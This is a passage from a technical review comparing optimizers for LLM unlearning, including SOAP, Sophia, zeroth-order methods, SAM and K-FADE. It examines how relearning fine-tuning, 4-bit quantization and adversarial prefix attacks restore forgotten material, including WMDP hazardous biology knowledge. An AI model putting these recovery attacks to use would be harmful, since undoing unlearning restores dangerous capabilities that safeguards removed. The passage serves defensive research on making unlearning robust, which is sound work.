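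The test compared SOAP only with AdamW and left out Muon, which uses no curvature estimate, so it can't show whether SOAP's curvature estimate made the forgetting last. Choi and colleagues suggest that with RMU, SOAP moved the hidden states for forget-set questions further, so more training was needed to bring them back. Another optimizer might move them as far with a larger learning rate.

### Quantization and simpler optimizers

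*Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study from SOUL's research group, suggests the opposite. It ranked optimizers by how much information about the loss they use, from zeroth-order methods, which use no gradients, up to second-order ones. Methods lower in this ranking often produced more durable forgetting.

Lang and colleagues tested Sophia only under 4-bit quantization. They ran NPO on MUSE's books and news articles with Sophia, Adam, 8-bit Adam and 1-bit Adam, which keeps only the sign of each weight's update. All four models forgot about equally well before quantization. Afterwards, the Sophia models regained the most forgotten material. Adam also did badly, while 1-bit Adam did much better. The paper shows Sophia's results in a graph but not in its tables.

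The tables do show that quantization can undo first-order unlearning almost completely. On the news articles, unlearning with Adam reduced the verbatim recall score from 58.4 to 0.9. Quantization then raised it to 34.0, nearly the same as the 34.2 for the original model quantized the same way. On the books, quantization raised the score from 0 to 48.5, compared with 85.3 for the quantized original.

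#### Why might Sophia do worse?

Lang and colleagues argue that compressed updates have an advantage because rounding an update to a few values makes it insensitive to small disturbances. But 1-bit Adam rounds the updates, not the weights, so its final weights don't lie on a coarse grid and won't necessarily survive rounding any better.

A simpler explanation may be that 1-bit Adam moves the weights further. Adam takes small steps when gradients are noisy, whereas 1-bit Adam still moves each weight by the full learning rate. Larger total changes are more likely to survive rounding. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work in which raising the learning rate made unlearning more robust to quantization.

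That explanation doesn't easily fit Sophia, though, because with SOUL's constants Sophia would also move most noisy weights by the full learning rate, and its curvature estimate would have almost no effect. Lang and colleagues list the settings for their other optimizers but not for Sophia, so it's hard to tell whether curvature, step length or tuning made it fragile. The result is a reason for caution about using Sophia with NPO, but it provides little evidence about K-FADE, which uses a different curvature estimate and takes only a few large steps.

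### Zeroth-order updates and randomized smoothing

Lang and colleagues' strongest claims concern zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the slope from changes in the loss. It picks a random direction $u$, measures the loss $f$ after a small move each way, and uses the difference:

$$\hat\nabla f(\theta) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(\theta + \mu u_i) - f(\theta - \mu u_i)}{2\mu}\, u_i$$

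Here $\mu$ is the size of the move and $q$ is the number of random directions. The estimate is very noisy because a few directions out of billions give little information about the full gradient.

On average, however, it follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, $f_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_u[f(\theta + \mu u)]$, which averages the loss over random moves around the current weights. Minimizing this smoothed loss is called randomized smoothing. Suppose a forget loss with one weight has two valleys. The loss is 0 within 0.1 of the narrow valley's centre, 0.2 within 1 of the wide valley's centre, and 1 everywhere else. Minimizing the original loss would lead to the narrow valley. If we instead average over random shifts of up to 0.5 in either direction, four-fifths of the shifts from the narrow valley's centre leave the valley, so the smoothed loss there is 0.8. At the centre of the wide valley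 it is still 0.2. Minimizing the smoothed loss therefore leads to the wide valley, where a small later change to the weight can't undo the forgetting.

This rationale requires $\mu$ to be comparable to the distance that relearning or quantization moves the weights. If $\mu$ is much smaller, the smoothed loss is nearly the same as the original. Lang and colleagues don't compare the two distances, but they show that the zeroth-order and Adam solutions lie in different regions. Scores changed along the straight line between those two sets of weights, but stayed stable between the Adam and compressed-gradient solutions. These results don't show that the zeroth-order region is wider.

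#### Relearning the books

The next table shows results for NPO on MUSE's book corpus. The knowledge scores measure how well the model answers questions about the forgotten and retained material. Relearning means 100 steps of fine-tuning on part of the forget set. Hybrid alternates between Adam and zeroth-order updates. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a first-order method that seeks flat regions of the forget loss.

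| Optimizer | Verbatim recall | After quantization | Forgotten knowledge | After relearning | Retained knowledge | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Adam | 0 | 48.5 | 0 | 34.8 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| 1-bit Adam | 0 | 30.7 | 0 | 25.8 | 35.9 | 52.5 |
| Adam with smoothing | 0 | 34.5 | 0 | 23.4 | 54.6 | 49.9 |
| SAM | 0 | 30.0 | 0 | 22.5 | 35.2 | 46.0 |
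| Zeroth-order | 20.7 | 16.2 | 23.9 | 16.4 | 36.6 | 21.1 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54.8 | 38.5 |

Lang and colleagues did not test Sophia in any of their relearning experiments, including those on WMDP and TOFU, so it is missing from the table. The study therefore provides no evidence that second-order unlearning is easier to reverse by fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning lowered even the original model's score for forgotten knowledge, from 59.4 to 36.8, so the lower figure is the right baseline for the relearning scores. Adam's 34.8 is therefore an almost complete recovery.

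The zeroth-order model forgot less at first, and after relearning it scored 16.4 on the forgotten material. But its score on retained material also fell sharply, to 21.1, which may explain much of its apparent resistance to relearning. Its forgotten-material score after relearning was 78% of its retained-material score, compared with 73% for the original model and 68% for Adam, so by this measure it showed no lasting forgetting specific to the target books. It did better than Adam's model on commonsense and science questions, so the damage wasn't general. With GradDiff, the zeroth-order model scored 4.0 on forgotten material and 11.0 on retained material, which suggests some targeted forgetting, but it could answer few questions about either.

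Adding smoothing to Adam lowered the score after relearning from 34.8 to 23.4, a smaller benefit than the zeroth-order method gave. This suggests that smoothing is not the main reason for the robustness. The rest of the zeroth-order advantage may come from its noise, its longer training or the lost knowledge.

#### The hybrid method

The hybrid results look much better, with no measured recovery from either attack, but they may not show that the model forgot the books. Even a model that had never seen the books could learn something from the relearning passages, so a score of exactly 0 suggests that the hybrid model is failing on the topic rather than ignorant of it. The hybrid model also scored 28.4% on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and 23.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Guessing gives about 25% on both, and the original model scored 50.0% and 37.3%. Adam did nearly as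 much damage, with scores of 31.0% and 27.3%, so these NPO runs were poor in general.

The tuning also favoured the methods with zeroth-order updates. Lang and colleagues searched learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for Adam on the books, and from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the zeroth-order and hybrid methods. Adam trained for one epoch and the others for up to 1,000 steps. Since a larger learning rate can itself help forgetting survive quantization, Adam at 5 × 10⁻⁵ would be a useful control.

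### Penalizing curvature instead of dividing by it

Curvature can also enter the objective. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as an opponent that can move the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the worst possible direction:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

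The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten, so the opponent tries to raise it. This is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) applied only to the forget loss. SAM was originally a way to help ordinary models generalize.

For a small $\rho$, the opponent's best move is straight up the gradient, $\delta = \rho v$, where $v$ is the gradient of $\ell_f$ scaled to length 1. The forget loss then becomes approximately $\ell_f + \rho\,\|\nabla \ell_f\|$, whose gradient is

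$$\nabla \ell_f + \rho H v$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the forget loss. SAM doesn't need to build $H$, because the ordinary gradient at the shifted weights $\theta + \rho v$ is already close to this sum. Each step therefore needs an extra forget gradient and no curvature matrix. In Lang and colleagues' timing on the book corpus, NPO took 35.9 minutes with SAM and 18.9 with Adam.

SAM uses curvature for a different purpose from K-FADE and Sophia. Suppose two forget losses have the form $\tfrac12 h w^2$, one with $h = 100$ and the other with $h = 1$. Shifting $w$ by 0.1 from the minimum raises the first loss to 0.5 and the second only to 0.005. SAM favours the flatter one. Newton's method divides the slope by $h$ and reaches $w = 0$ in one step in either case. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can't settle in the sharper minimum, because each step multiplies $w$ by $-9$. Dividing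 by curvature makes such sharp minima reachable, which could in theory make second-order forgetting more fragile. It is unclear whether this happened with Sophia, because its curvature estimate may have had little effect on the updates.

K-FADE divides the gradient by the curvature of the outputs on the retain set, while SAM reduces the curvature of the forget loss. The methods could be combined because K-FADE could precondition a SAM gradient as easily as an ordinary one.

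#### Results on WMDP

Fan and colleagues unlearned WMDP's biology material from Zephyr-7B with NPO, then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 60 forget-set texts. They tried SAM and four other ways of smoothing the loss. They report one minus accuracy on the hazardous questions, but the table shows accuracy.

| Method | MMLU | Before relearning | 20 texts, once | 40 texts, once | 60 texts, once | 20 texts, three times |
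|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO with randomized smoothing | 41% | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with a curvature penalty | 43% | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 48% |
| NPO with a gradient penalty | 45% | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| NPO with averaged weights | 46% | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

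Zephyr's accuracy before unlearning is about 64%, so plain NPO lost almost all of its effect after one pass of fine-tuning on 60 texts. SAM slowed the recovery in every setting but lowered MMLU by two points. It also protected better than the explicit curvature penalty, which reduces curvature more directly. Fan and colleagues set SAM's $\rho$ to 0.01. They found little benefit at 0.001, while 0.1 interfered with unlearning.

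All these models were badly damaged before the attack, with MMLU scores between 41% and 46%, compared with about 58% for the original. RMU scored 57%, but relearning reversed its effects more easily than those of NPO with SAM, even when Fan and colleagues added SAM to RMU. They attribute this to RMU changing only three layers while the attacker can change all of them. K-FADE changed only four layers on WMDP, so it may have the same weakness.

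SAM also helped when Fan and colleagues fine-tuned on news, maths problems or film reviews instead of forget texts. They then attacked the models with adversarial prefixes, which a search algorithm optimizes to make the model answer. Plain NPO lost much of its suppression, while NPO with SAM or randomized smoothing lost none. Plain NPO had barely changed the first few tokens of the model's answers, which may have made the search easier. This prompt attack is much stronger than the one on SOUL and would be worth repeating on models trained with Sophia.

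SAM's advantage was less consistent in Lang and colleagues' later tests on MUSE. After relearning, SAM with NPO lowered the score for forgotten knowledge from 34.8 to 22.5 on the books, but only from 50.0 to 47.6 on the news articles. With GradDiff, SAM made little difference on the books (30.4 against 31.6 for Adam) and did slightly worse than Adam on the news (51.3 against 48.2).

### Were the attacks strong enough?

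Fan and colleagues' attacks exposed the weakness of plain NPO, but they were too short to establish that unlearning with SAM lasts. With SAM, accuracy after one, two and three passes through 20 texts was 30%, 37% and 41%, and it was still rising when the test ended. Using more varied texts raised accuracy more than repeating the same ones. One pass through 60 texts gives the model as many training examples as three passes through 20, but it raised accuracy to 55% instead of 41%. An attacker who trained for longer on more texts would probably recover more.

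McKinney and colleagues' 200 steps covered 1,600 sequences, over 25 times as many as the largest of Fan and colleagues' WMDP attacks in the table above, so K-FADE failed a much longer test than the one in which SAM did well. K-FADE's failure after training on harmless papers is also more informative than a failure after training on forget texts, which could have taught the model some answers again. No published comparison has tested K-FADE and SAM against the same attack, so K-FADE may not be the weaker of the two.

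SOAP's success on TOFU is also hard to compare. The attacker had only 40 questions, and hazardous knowledge from pretraining may be easier to recover than TOFU's recently learned facts. Running McKinney and colleagues' attack on Choi and colleagues' WMDP models would test this directly, since both groups used Zephyr-7B.

Longer attacks are harder to interpret because, with enough training on forget texts, any model will learn the material, including one that never knew it. Choi and colleagues handle this well on TOFU by using a retrained model. On WMDP, the best substitute is to train on text that doesn't contain the answers. A real attacker would also try several learning rates and keep the best result, but McKinney and colleagues report only one learning rate. That rate restored most of the knowledge after K-FADE, so a wider search would only strengthen their conclusion about K-FADE, but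 it could change the conclusion for SAM and SOAP, which resisted the attack.

### What a probe would add

There is much less evidence from hidden states. Neither Jia and colleagues nor McKinney and colleagues trained a probe; both judged their unlearned models only by their outputs. The closest measurement to a probe for a second-order method is from Choi and colleagues, who compared hidden states before and after RMU. SOAP moved the states for forget-set examples further than AdamW did, while the states for retain-set examples moved about as far with either optimizer.

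The distance that unlearning moves a model's hidden states doesn't show whether the information is gone. If unlearning added the same large vector to every state, the differences between states would be unchanged, and a probe could read them as easily as before. RMU pushes the states towards one fixed vector. If it moved each state halfway there, the differences would be half as large, but a linear probe could still separate the states. The information disappears from that layer only when the states become nearly identical, and it may still be present in earlier layers.

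For WMDP, McKinney and colleagues used K-FADE to change only layers 3 to 6, so for any given text the hidden states entering layer 3 match the original model's exactly. Probes trained on the later layers of the original and unlearned models could show where the answers stop being readable, if they do. On TOFU, the same test could include the retrained model. If a probe answered questions about forgotten authors no better on the K-FADE model than on the retrained one, that would be better evidence of removal than a high forget quality, which depends only on output probabilities.
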